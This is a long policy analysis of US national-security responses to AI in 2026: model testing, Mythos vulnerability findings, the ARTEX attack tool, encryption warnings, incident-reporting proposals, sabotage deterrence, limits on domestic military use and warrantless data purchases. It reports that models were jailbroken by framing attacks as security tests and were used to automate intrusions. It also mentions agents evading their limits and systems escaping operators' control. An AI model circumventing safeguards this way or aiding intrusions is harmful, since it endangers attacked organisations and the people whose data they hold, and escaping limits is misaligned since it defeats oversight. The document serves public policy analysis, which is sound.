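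CAISI could not block the release in such a case. It also has little protection from political pressure. Tom's Hardware reports that Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, lost his job as director after four days, and that White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic. Members of Congress have drafted bills to give the center a permanent legal basis, but none had passed by May.

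AISI's position is weaker still, because the leading models it tests belong to foreign companies. When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models in June, AISI was among those that lost access to Mythos, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*. A British statute could give AISI power over companies that do business in Britain but could not override an American export control.

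### What the June 2026 order made binding

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, binds government agencies but lets developers decline to take part. The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 30 days to strengthen the government's own networks. CISA had to issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies and make defensive tools easier to get for state governments and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The order does not require any of these recipients to use the tools.

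The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. AI can find flaws faster than people can repair them, and several teams may report the same one to an overworked programmer. The clearinghouse is meant to divide up the searching, confirm that reported flaws are real and decide which repairs should go out first. Companies join voluntarily. The Attorney General must also prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing criminal laws.

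A developer with a new model can ask whether it counts as a "covered frontier model", which depends on how good the model is at hacking. The NSA's director decides this using a classified set of tests. If the model does count, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. These partners can then find and repair weaknesses in important systems before the model is released more widely. The order states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

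Officials finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the participating companies agreed to its terms, but the threshold and the list of trusted partners stayed secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reported that it covers only closed models, which users reach through the developer's own service, and not open models, which anyone can download and run.

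Agencies have good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them, and attackers might learn something from them. But this does not explain why the criteria for choosing trusted partners are also secret. Early access to a powerful model is commercially valuable, and officials could use it to reward their friends. Protect Democracy's lawsuit raises a related but unproven allegation that the secrecy could hide manipulation of AI models and corruption (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

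Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that government-funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the models, while the agencies keep the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. She accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but points out that these centres already have secure buildings, expert staff and Defense Department contracts. Those contracts make the centres independent of AI companies but not of the Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs.

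Some lawyers doubt that the arrangement is as voluntary as it looks. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a client note from the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes it as "voluntary in form" but backed by substantial institutions. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline, and other developers must have noticed. In September Google gave the government early access to its Gemini 4 Argon model, which The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* describes as voluntary. Outsiders cannot tell whether Google would have done the same without that precedent, or whether the government's review changed the model.

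### Mythos and the classified systems

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic decided not to release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first. More than 40 had it in April 2026. The NSA was using it, but CISA, which advises banks and power plants, had no access, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). An Anthropic official said the company had briefed CISA on what the model could do.

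On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, the Intelligence Committee's vice-chair, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and Cyber Command. Warner was arguing for compulsory testing of models before release. Based on his remark, some social media users claimed that Mythos had hacked the NSA, but Straight Arrow's fact check found that he was describing an internal exercise, in which testers attack their own organisation's networks to find weaknesses.

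The public evidence supports a weaker claim than Warner's. An unnamed American official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had run such a test and that Mythos had found flaws in highly sensitive government systems, some of them within hours. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*, the official added that the model could not necessarily exploit the flaws that quickly. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

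The difference matters because attackers can use a flaw only if they can reach it. Classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, and testers often start with access that a real intruder would first have to gain. Nobody has said publicly whether these testers did, how many systems they tried, or how much of the work people did. Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner's remark in *The Economist*, later wrote that it would be a mistake to read it literally. He thought the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions, and he regretted leaving out those caveats.

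It is also unclear how far Mythos was ahead of other models. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists wrote to the administration that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but not uniquely good. They were asking the government to lift its export controls, so they had a reason to play down the danger. If they were right, the NSA has to assume that other people can find some of the same flaws with other models.

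The exercise protected the government's secrets only if somebody fixed the flaws, and no agency has published an account of the fixes. The *New York Times* reported on 23 June that the NSA had lost access to Mythos during the administration's dispute with Anthropic, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026). If so, the government interrupted its own defensive work.

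### The ARTEX alert

An agency that cannot prevent attacks can at least tell people how to prepare for them. On 13 November the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a free tool that a Chinese engineer had released that summer to help organisations test their defences. Users connect ARTEX to a separate AI model, and it directs the model through the stages of an intrusion, from studying the target to copying out its data.

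The alert warned that people with little technical skill could use ARTEX to attack many organisations at once. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* summarises the alert's evidence. Some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access in under three hours. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Another attack, on customers of a backup service, opened a way into more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts.

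The attackers mostly used Chinese models, above all cheap ones from the company DeepSeek. According to the FBI, these had no observable safeguards if the user described the attack as a security test. CAISI had reported a similar weakness more than a year earlier, in September 2025. When its testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, an earlier DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. But the American government could not make a Chinese company fix the weakness or recall copies that people had already downloaded. The new testing framework would not have helped either, since it leaves out open models.

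ARTEX may also have been used in attacks on the agencies themselves. American officials told the *New York Times* that hackers linked to China had probably broken into several government systems with its help. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* says the newspaper's report linked the tool to suspected intrusions at the Agriculture Department and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police use. A CIA system for analysing public information was also breached, though an official said that nothing classified was exposed.

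In its alert, the FBI did not connect ARTEX to these breaches or blame China for them, and the Chinese embassy denied the accusation. Microsoft has found a China-aligned hacking group using ARTEX against hundreds of organisations, but that does not show that the group entered the government's systems. Investigators had not established whether the hackers took anything particularly sensitive.

The FBI's warning came late. Attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August, and its developer had withdrawn the original version on 8 October after reports of abuse. The advice could still help, because tools of this kind mainly try known, unpatched flaws, according to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*. An organisation that installs updates promptly can therefore block many of the attempts. The FBI has not published a count of organisations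 that did so because of the alert.

CISA later issued its own warning about such tools, but it has fewer people to help organizations such as small hospitals, where a written alert is of limited use if nobody can act on it. The agency had lost nearly a third of its staff since January 2025, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026). Later in June the administration promised to rehire 600, a pledge Warner welcomed in *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Secretary Mullin's Pledge* (2026).

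### The warning about encryption

In December 2026 the NSA warned of an attack that may not yet be possible. Encryption protects bank transfers, medical records and military messages by scrambling them with a mathematical problem that is easy to set but extremely hard to reverse without the key. Specialists have long expected large quantum computers to eventually solve the problems behind today's most common methods, so they have designed "post-quantum" methods, based on other problems, which should withstand both quantum and ordinary computers.

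AI could make the old methods unsafe sooner by finding mathematical shortcuts. Leading AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in present-day encryption, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. An official would not name the companies, and the nature of the discovery is not public. It was separate from a theoretical finding, published by Anthropic the same week, about how quantum computers might attack a post-quantum method.

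CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA told operators of military and intelligence networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, and to isolate and monitor any system they could not yet upgrade. Yet in a joint statement with CISA and the National Cyber Director, the NSA said the recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to encryption.

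The two messages are compatible. Replacing encryption across a large organisation takes years, and foreign agencies are already storing encrypted messages they hope to read later. Data a government encrypts with a stronger method today should stay secret for longer, but an upgrade cannot protect what somebody has already copied. An outsider cannot judge how urgent the work is without knowing what the companies found. The case for acting anyway is that most organisations will need the upgrade eventually, so doing it early wastes relatively little.

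### From voluntary reports to a legal duty

The encryption warning depended on companies telling the government what they knew, but companies have less reason to report their own mistakes. In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents act without instructions and get around the limits set for them. ExecutiveGov's summary groups the practices into preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. Under these practices, a company should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that it has contained the problem before agents resume work, and notify the government.

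Alejandro Ortega (2025), in *AI Threats to National Security Can Be Countered Through an Incident Regime*, proposed making such duties compulsory. His scheme works as follows:

1. Before deploying a frontier model, its developer writes a "national security case", which argues, with evidence, that the model is safe enough to deploy.
2. The law defines which later events count as incidents. These could include an AI-assisted attack on a power grid or a system that escapes its operators' control.
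3. When an incident occurs, the developer must notify a government agency.
4. The agency takes part in revising the developer's safety and security procedures, so that the same thing is less likely to happen again.

Ortega took the components from American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Companies in those fields cannot keep a serious accident to themselves, so others can learn from it. Flying has become far safer over the decades that airlines have worked under such rules, although better aircraft and training also contributed. There is no comparable record for AI.

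The proposal would improve on the present system mainly by making it an offence to fail to report. An agency could also receive a report before anyone had worked out whose mandate applied. But the proposal deals with models after deployment, and OpenAI had not yet released one of the models behind the Hugging Face attack, so lawmakers would have to cover internal testing as well. They would also have to decide who receives the reports. An intelligence agency would have the technical skill, but the logs of a failed AI system may contain customers' private conversations, and Congress has good historical reasons to keep those away from intelligence agencies.

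### Helping developers guard their models

A hostile state can save years of research by stealing an American model. NSPM-11's partnerships with willing companies are meant to make such theft harder. The Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA can share intelligence about hackers, carry out practice attacks, help secure data centres and pay for security research that companies could not do alone.

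The memorandum specifically mentions "malicious distillation". To distil a model, someone sends it a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The copy is usually worse than the original, but it costs much less to make than a model trained from scratch. The questions can come through thousands of ordinary-looking accounts, so nobody has to steal a password. An intelligence agency might be able to tell a company that many of these accounts belong to one foreign group.

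Protecting the model itself from theft requires stronger defences. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights. They set out five levels of security, the highest of which should stop most operations by the most capable states. They concluded that developers could not reach that level without years of work and help from national security agencies. This is a strong argument for government assistance, but it does not show that the assistance now on offer works, and NSPM-11 requires no public report on the partnerships.

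The same help can bring agencies further into American workplaces, because the memorandum lets them assist with "personnel vetting", or checking whether a company's employees might be spies. A laboratory that employs researchers from many countries has good reason to want this. But unless the company and the agency agree on safeguards, a researcher could lose a job over secret information that he or she cannot see or correct.

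### Disrupting attackers

AI companies can sometimes stop an attack themselves, because the attackers are their customers. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers it linked to the Chinese government were using its model Claude to automate much of a campaign against about 30 targets. It shut the operation down and notified those affected. The hackers succeeded in a small number of cases, according to The Independent's *Anthropic warns of AI-driven hacking campaign linked to China*. This is some of the clearest public evidence of a state's AI-driven attack being interrupted, although the account comes from the company that sells the model.

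A developer can't see how hackers use a model on their own computers, so the agencies have to do this work. In December 2023 the FBI used a deletion warrant, as it had in 2021, this time to clean hundreds of American routers that Chinese state hackers were using to hide their activity. The operation stopped the hackers from using those routers, but an old router could be infected again if its owner restarted it without securing it.

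ARTEX is even harder to disrupt. After the original disappeared from the internet, others kept sharing copies, and in early November researchers could still see more than 1,600 control panels for the tool. Its users' one weakness is that many of them depend on someone else's AI service. Amazon found attackers stealing the digital keys that give access to paid models, then using those models to search for more keys. Companies can quickly cancel a stolen key, which would slow such a group down, but the group could switch to a free model.

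### Deterring rivals by sabotage

All of these measures respond to people who already have dangerous AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a way to stop a rival state from getting the most dangerous kind. The paper calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

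Their argument is about superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The first government to have it might be able to dominate every other country, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals would find both outcomes intolerable, so they would attack the project before it succeeded. Large AI projects are vulnerable because they depend on huge data centres, a great deal of electricity and many employees. If every government expects its rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance, none has much to gain from trying.

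A state would first spy on a rival's AI work, and its hackers might then covertly sabotage a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack power plants or cooling systems and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make this sequence clear in advance and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They think the major powers are already in roughly this position, whether or not they have adopted it as a policy.

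Critics doubt that the threat would work. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the plan would need substantial changes to meet the conditions for deterrence. One difficulty is deciding when to attack. An important advance in AI can be harder to recognize than a missile launch, because it may be a few pages of mathematics, and governments may disagree about whether it matters. An agency that misjudges a rival's progress could start a needless conflict or act too late.

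In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens a country with retaliation if it attacks. The AI version is aimed at a country that has attacked nobody, so the threat is believable only if the country making it is willing to strike first in peacetime. The target could also spread its computing across many sites or put it underground, and it might have nuclear weapons.

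Supporters can answer that deterrence has never needed perfect information, and that the alternative may be an unrestrained race. They can also point out that states have sabotaged technology before without starting a war. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malicious software widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which destroyed roughly a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran did not go to war, but it replaced the machines and continued enriching uranium. The case suggests that covert sabotage can delay a programme, which achieves much less than persuading a government to give one up.

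A US president who wanted the CIA to sabotage a foreign laboratory would have to approve the covert action in writing and inform the congressional intelligence committees. Citizens would probably not learn of it unless it leaked or the other country retaliated. They would bear the risk of retaliation without having had a say in the operation, and greater secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to check whether the threat had been real.

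## Limits on using the armed forces at home

The armed forces could help a city recover from an AI-enabled attack, or run software that watches a crowd for the police. In the United States, the main limit on such work is the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, named after the citizens a sheriff could once summon to help enforce the law. After the Civil War, federal troops in the South protected the voting rights of former slaves, and Southern Democrats wanted them gone. The bill's sponsor, William Kimmel, also made the broader argument that a president could use soldiers to provoke resistance and then "substitute his will for law", as Judge Charles Breyer recounts in *Newsom v. Trump* (N.D. Cal. 2025).

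### What the Posse Comitatus Act forbids

The Posse Comitatus Act bans using "any part" of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force to execute the laws without express authority. Congress added the Navy, Marine Corps and Space Force in 2021. The act covers the National Guard, a part-time force that normally answers to state governors, only while it is in federal service. A governor can therefore give Guard members police work that the president usually cannot. The act does not cover the FBI or CISA, which are civilian agencies outside the Defense Department.

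Congress never defined "execute the laws". Judges ask whether the military exercised "regulatory, proscriptive, or compulsory" power over civilians, took a direct and active part in law enforcement, or became so involved that it pervaded the civilian authorities' work. Breyer treats these as versions of one test, which separates direct involvement from indirect help. For example, the Navy could hold and transport a prisoner for the FBI, and the Air Force could tell civilian officials about an unidentified aircraft.

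The closest precedent for AI is *United States v. Dreyer*. In 2010 Steve Logan, a Navy investigator, used a program called RoundUp to find people sharing child pornography online. According to the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Michael Dreyer*, he was a civilian employee stationed in Georgia, but his search covered military and civilian computers throughout Washington state. The appeals court held that this violated restrictions related to the Posse Comitatus Act, as reported in Ryan's *United States v. Dreyer* (2015). An undated Air Force paper, *Posse Comitatus Guidance*, treats civil servants as generally outside the act if they are not under direct military supervision. After *Dreyer*, military lawyers can't safely assume that hiring a civilian to run the software avoids the restrictions.

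The court nevertheless allowed prosecutors to keep the evidence because it wanted to give the government a chance to correct itself first, according to the ABA Journal's *9th Circuit*. Criminal penalties are not much of a threat either. The Congressional Research Service knows of only a handful of prosecutions and concludes that compliance ordinarily depends on the military's self-restraint.

### When the military may help

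The Insurrection Act lets a president use troops to enforce the law directly in these situations:

- A state's legislature or governor asks for help against an insurrection.
- Rebellion or unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts.
- Violence or a conspiracy deprives people of their constitutional rights, and the state cannot or will not protect them.
- Violence or a conspiracy obstructs federal law.

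Dwight Eisenhower used the act in 1957 to enforce school desegregation in Little Rock, Arkansas. If a president invoked it today, the military could presumably use its AI systems for police work. The Fourth Amendment's limits on searches and arrests would still apply.

A group of narrower statutes, which Congress began passing in 1981 to get the military's help against drug smuggling, covers information and equipment.

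| Section of Title 10 | Rule |
|---|---|
| 271 | The military may give police relevant information that it collected in the normal course of training or operations |
| 272 | It may lend them equipment and facilities |
| 273 | It may train them to use the equipment and give expert advice |
| 274 | Its staff may operate equipment for them, but apart from listed tasks such as tracking aircraft, they may not directly participate in a police operation |
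| 275 | The Defense Secretary must issue rules that keep service members from directly participating in searches, seizures and arrests, unless another law allows it |

Defense Department Directive 3025.18 sets the procedure for helping civilian authorities. An agency normally asks in writing, and officials consider whether the help would be legal, whether it could involve lethal force, and whether the task suits the department, along with the risk, cost and effect on military readiness. In an emergency, a local commander can respond to a civilian official's request without waiting for approval from Washington, to save lives, prevent suffering or limit great property damage. The commander must reassess the need within 72 hours and may not use this authority to coerce civilians. The directive cannot create an exception to the Posse Comitatus Act, but most of the work it covers, such as rescue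 and transport, needs none because it does not involve executing the law.

### The rulings on Los Angeles and Chicago

In June 2025, during protests against immigration raids, Trump took command of 4,000 members of the California National Guard and sent Guard troops and about 700 Marines to Los Angeles. He relied on section 12406 rather than the Insurrection Act. Section 12406 lets a president call up the Guard during a rebellion or when he is "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law. No president had used that law over a governor's objection before, according to JURIST's *Federal judge orders Trump to end California National Guard federalization* (2025). California challenged both the call-up and what the troops did afterwards.

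On 23 December 2025, in *Trump v. Illinois*, the Supreme Court refused by six votes to three to let a similar call-up near Chicago go ahead. The majority thought that "regular forces" probably meant the regular military. On this reading, a president may call up the Guard only where he could lawfully use the military to enforce the law and the military would be unable to do so. The government had not identified any authority for using the military this way in Illinois. WKNO's *Supreme Court rules against Trump in National Guard case* (2025) notes that the decision was preliminary and set no precedent, but the administration soon withdrew its Guard troops from Illinois, California and Oregon.

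In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one that the call-up of the California National Guard had been unlawful. The majority defined a rebellion as a violent, armed, organised and open uprising against the government as a whole, and rejected the claim that Los Angeles had faced one. A broader definition could have let a president call up troops against peaceful protesters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the court should not have ruled because the administration wanted to drop its appeal. UA.News' *US court rules Trump's California National Guard deployment unlawful* reports that the decision binds future panels of the court and that the Guard's deployment in Washington, D.C., continues under a different law.

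The legality of the troops' conduct in Los Angeles remains a separate dispute. In September 2025 Breyer ruled that they had violated the Posse Comitatus Act by blocking traffic, setting up perimeters and controlling crowds around immigration and drug raids. Their training slides listed 12 forbidden police activities, including crowd control and security patrols. But the Defense Department had told commanders that four of these were allowed when troops were protecting federal staff, property or functions. Breyer found no such exception in the act.

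Breyer ordered the department to stop using troops in California for police work, including "evidence collection". The appeals court temporarily suspended his order the same month. In January 2026 it put the case on hold until it resolved related appeals from California and Oregon, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Newsom v. Trump* (2026). The October ruling concerned only the call-up, so it did not decide whether Breyer had interpreted the Posse Comitatus Act correctly.

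Trump could still try to deploy troops under the Insurrection Act or claim that the Constitution itself gives him the power. Just Security argues that the Supreme Court's reasoning creates new obstacles to both. Homeland Security News Wire's *Presidential Discretion and the Insurrection Act* raises the concern that losing section 12406 has made him more likely to use the Act. Both may be right, because a president with fewer options may choose a legally risky one.

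### What military intelligence may collect

The military's intelligence units, including the NSA, must also follow Manual 5240.01, which the Defense Secretary and the Attorney General approved in 2016. A unit may deliberately collect information about a US person only if the information fits one of 13 categories and the unit reasonably believes that an authorised mission requires it. The categories include foreign intelligence, threats to safety and publicly available information.

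The unit must use the least intrusive method feasible, and it may not collect information solely to monitor people exercising their right to free speech. The word "solely" still allows collection that has another purpose, and a unit can often cite a safety concern. Software that can read millions of posts also lets a unit collect much more "publicly available" information than it could before.

The manual's definition of collection is well suited to AI. Information now counts as collected as soon as a unit receives it, whereas under the previous regulation it counted only after an employee had received it for official use. A unit therefore cannot claim that data read only by a machine was never collected. The definition excludes data that passes through the unit's computers momentarily and data that the unit stores for another federal agency without being able to use it for intelligence.

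People who suspect the military of watching them may still find it hard to get a court to hear their case. After Christopher Pyle exposed Army spying in 1970, Arlo Tatum and other activists sued, arguing that the surveillance discouraged political activity. The Supreme Court rejected their case 5–4 in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972). It ruled that a "chilling" effect was not enough on its own and that the activists had not shown a specific present harm or a threat of specific future harm.

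The Court did not decide whether the surveillance was legal, but it said that judges could hear claims from people actually injured by a military intrusion into civilian life. Breyer cited that passage when he let California's case proceed, because the troops had intruded on the state's power to police itself.

### A protest watched by software

Suppose the Department of Homeland Security expects a large protest outside a federal building in Denver. It asks the Army to use an AI system on a base in Virginia to analyse street-camera video and public posts. The system identifies people it rates as likely to become violent and sends their names to federal officers in Denver. The president has not invoked the Insurrection Act, and no soldier goes to Colorado.

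Directive 3025.18 governs the request. Officials can assess it much as they would a request for trucks, but a single approval might cover thousands of automated searches. It is also unclear when a new purpose would require a new request. The wording of a request is a weak safeguard too. During the Los Angeles deployment, an Army representative advised agencies to write "detect, monitor, and report" instead of "surveillance", and Homeland Security could describe this system in the same words.

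Which section applies depends on who operates the system. If the Army gave Homeland Security a copy and trained its staff, sections 272 and 273 would probably cover the arrangement. Here the Army runs the system, so section 274 applies, and Army staff may not take a direct part in the police operation. An engineer who keeps the servers running seems to meet that condition, but one who adjusts how readily the system labels someone dangerous is much closer to choosing suspects.

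Different rules apply to the video and posts, depending on which unit receives them. An intelligence unit would have to follow Manual 5240.01, unless it merely stored the data for Homeland Security and could not use it for intelligence. That exception would not cover data it stored for Denver's own police, who are not a federal agency. For other Army units, Directive 5200.27 restricts collecting information about civilians who have no connection to the Defense Department. It allows an exception for civil disturbances, with high-level approval, if the trouble threatens to exceed what state and local police can handle. An ordinary protest would not meet that standard. (Phone-location data that an agency has bought raises further questions.)

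The analysis is the hardest part to classify. Under *Dreyer*, a software search can break the rules even when the person running it is across the country. But Logan started his own investigation, whereas in Denver a civilian agency asked for help. The Army could argue that it was only passing on information, as the Air Force did with the unidentified aircraft. This system, however, examines everyone in the crowd and picks out suspects, which is detective work. If officers relied on it all day, a judge could find that the military's work pervaded theirs.

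The wording of the statutes does not settle whether they apply to software. "Any part" of the Army could include a computer system, but in *United States v. Red Feather* (1975) a federal judge in South Dakota read the phrase as covering personnel, not equipment. Section 275 concerns participation by a "member" of the armed forces, which software is not. A literal reading would let the Army automate a task that it could not assign to a soldier. A court could avoid that result by holding the officers who configured the system responsible for what it does. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

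When federal officers stop or arrest someone on the list, the Fourth Amendment requires evidence about that person, and a score that nobody can explain may not be enough. The Posse Comitatus Act would matter again if the Army's system closed a road or locked a gate on its own, because that looks like compulsory military power over civilians, even with no soldier giving the orders.

A protester would have trouble challenging any of this. *Laird* rules out a lawsuit based only on the fear of being watched. Someone who was arrested would have a real injury but might never learn that Army software had picked them out. Colorado could sue as California did, though its case would be weaker if its own police had taken part.

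### Military help after an attack on infrastructure

If AI agents disabled power and water companies in several states, the urgent task would be to restore service. The Posse Comitatus Act would not prevent troops from helping, because repairing computers is not law enforcement, just as the Act allows them to help after a hurricane. Cyber Command has teams trained to remove intruders from networks. CISA has lost many of its staff, and few small utilities could hire enough specialists quickly.

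There is a small-scale precedent for using troops against a cyberattack at home. In July 2025, an attack overwhelmed the city of Saint Paul, and Minnesota's governor sent in the National Guard's cyber specialists. The Posse Comitatus Act did not apply to them because they remained under state command.

The main objection is that military specialists helping a hospital or telephone company could see a great deal of personal information, and section 271 might let the military pass some of it to the police. Their monitoring software could also remain on a company's network for years without the public noticing, whereas people would see soldiers who stayed too long in a flooded town. The specialists may not know a particular plant's equipment, and a hostile state could strike elsewhere while they are busy.

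A company might also refuse the help. Entering its network anyway would require separate legal authority, which a president might look for in the Insurrection Act. The act covers unlawful "combinations" and conspiracies as well as open, armed uprisings, and Congress did not define those terms, so they might cover an anonymous attack on computers. But the president would first have to order the insurgents to disperse and go home, which suggests that Congress had very different situations in mind.

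The case for military help is therefore strongest when the owner asks for repairs, and weaker for finding the culprits, because the FBI already does that and can get warrants. A written agreement could limit the troops to named systems, set an end date and forbid them to keep or share customers' data. If someone outside the military checked that the troops followed it, the agreement would meet most of the privacy objections without delaying repairs much.

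## Buying personal data instead of seeking a warrant

American police need a warrant to make a phone company hand over records of where a customer has been. Federal agencies, including the armed forces, can buy similar records from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal data. The agencies hold that they don't need a warrant to buy them. In the Denver example, Homeland Security might buy records of the movements of every phone that passed the federal building without involving a judge.

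### What counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". Police looking for evidence of a crime normally need a warrant, which a judge may issue only on probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will find evidence. These rules apply only if the police carry out a "search" in the legal sense. To decide whether something is a search, the Supreme Court has asked, since *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which the FBI had recorded a man's calls from a public phone booth, whether the government intruded on an expectation of privacy that society considers reasonable.

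The Court soon made a large exception. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), it held that a bank's customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily given them to the bank and so took the risk that the bank would pass them to the government. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials. This reasoning, known as the third-party doctrine, became much more important once phones and websites began recording much of what people do.

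*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. Police investigating a string of robberies had obtained a suspect's location records from his phone company without a warrant, and the Court held that getting seven days of such records was a search. It reasoned that people carry their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters, and that the records let police trace anyone's past movements, including those of people nobody suspected at the time. It also reasoned that people don't share this information by choice in the ordinary sense, because modern life is hard to manage without a phone and phones create the records automatically.

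The U.S. Supreme Court went further in June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*, which concerned a man who took $195,000 from a credit union in Virginia in 2019. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which makes a company identify phones that were near a crime scene. Google first gave them location data, without names, for 19 users whose phones had been within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. The police narrowed the list to nine and received two hours of each phone's movements, inside and outside that radius. They then asked for the names of three users, including Okello Chatrie.

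Six justices agreed that this was a search. The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to matter, and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's Location History service. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, replied that a single trip to a psychiatrist or a political rally can be private, and that police who can pick any two hours from a record of everything have "a virtual panopticon". She added that Google repeatedly prompted people to turn the service on without telling them how often it would record their location.

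The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid, and it did not question warrantless searches in an emergency. Google can no longer answer geofence warrants for Location History because it moved those records onto users' devices in July 2025. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that the Court had ruled on an obsolete procedure. But many other apps still collect location data, and brokers sell it.

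### What the agencies buy

Brokers collect data from phone apps and web browsers, mainly to sell to advertisers. KIOS's *Your data is everywhere. The government is buying it without a warrant* (2026) reports that police departments and federal agencies also buy it. In 2023 Kash Patel's predecessor as FBI director indicated that the bureau had backed away from buying location data derived from advertising. In March 2026 Senator Ron Wyden asked Patel to promise not to buy Americans' location data. Patel declined, and said that the bureau's purchases were lawful and had produced "some valuable intelligence". The FBI would not say which data it buys, so outsiders cannot check that claim.

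The Defense Department admits buying commercial data but has not revealed how much. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, a critical analysis from the Brennan Center, collects press reports of its purchases:

- Special Operations Command bought access to location data from several apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide.
- The Defense Intelligence Agency received phone location data that included devices in the United States.
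- Several branches of the military bought access to a database of internet traffic that grew by more than 100 billion records a day. In some cases it revealed which sites people had visited, or even what they had written.

After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, Congress restricted the programme and later ended it. That programme covered only phone records, but brokers also sell browsing histories, financial transactions and details of how people use their apps. According to Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense*, military and intelligence agencies buy these large datasets under Executive Order 12333.

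### Whether buying is searching

The agencies point out that *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* both concerned data that the government had compelled a company to hand over. A broker sells willingly, and many private companies buy from it. The Supreme Court has long let police examine things without a warrant if people leave them where others can get at them, such as household rubbish at the kerb. On this view, an FBI agent should be able to buy a file that advertisers buy every day.

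Agencies can also buy from brokers some records that phone and internet companies could not legally sell them directly. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 generally bars these companies from giving customers' records to the government without legal process. But it does not stop them from passing many of the same records to a private company, and it does not cover most brokers.

The best reply is that the Fourth Amendment protects the person whose movements the data reveal, and that person has not agreed to sell anything to the police. Kagan wrote that people who merely use their phones in ordinary ways do not give companies information that can be "freely passed on to the government". If that is right, it should make no difference to them whether the government pays for it. The comparison with rubbish is also weak, because people know when they have put a bag on the kerb, but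 few know that a step-counting app may be selling their location.

Buying data also removes a check that worked in Chatrie's case. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted that the police had first wanted further data and account details for all 19 users, and had narrowed the list only because Google insisted. A broker that earns more by selling more data has little reason to insist on such a limit.

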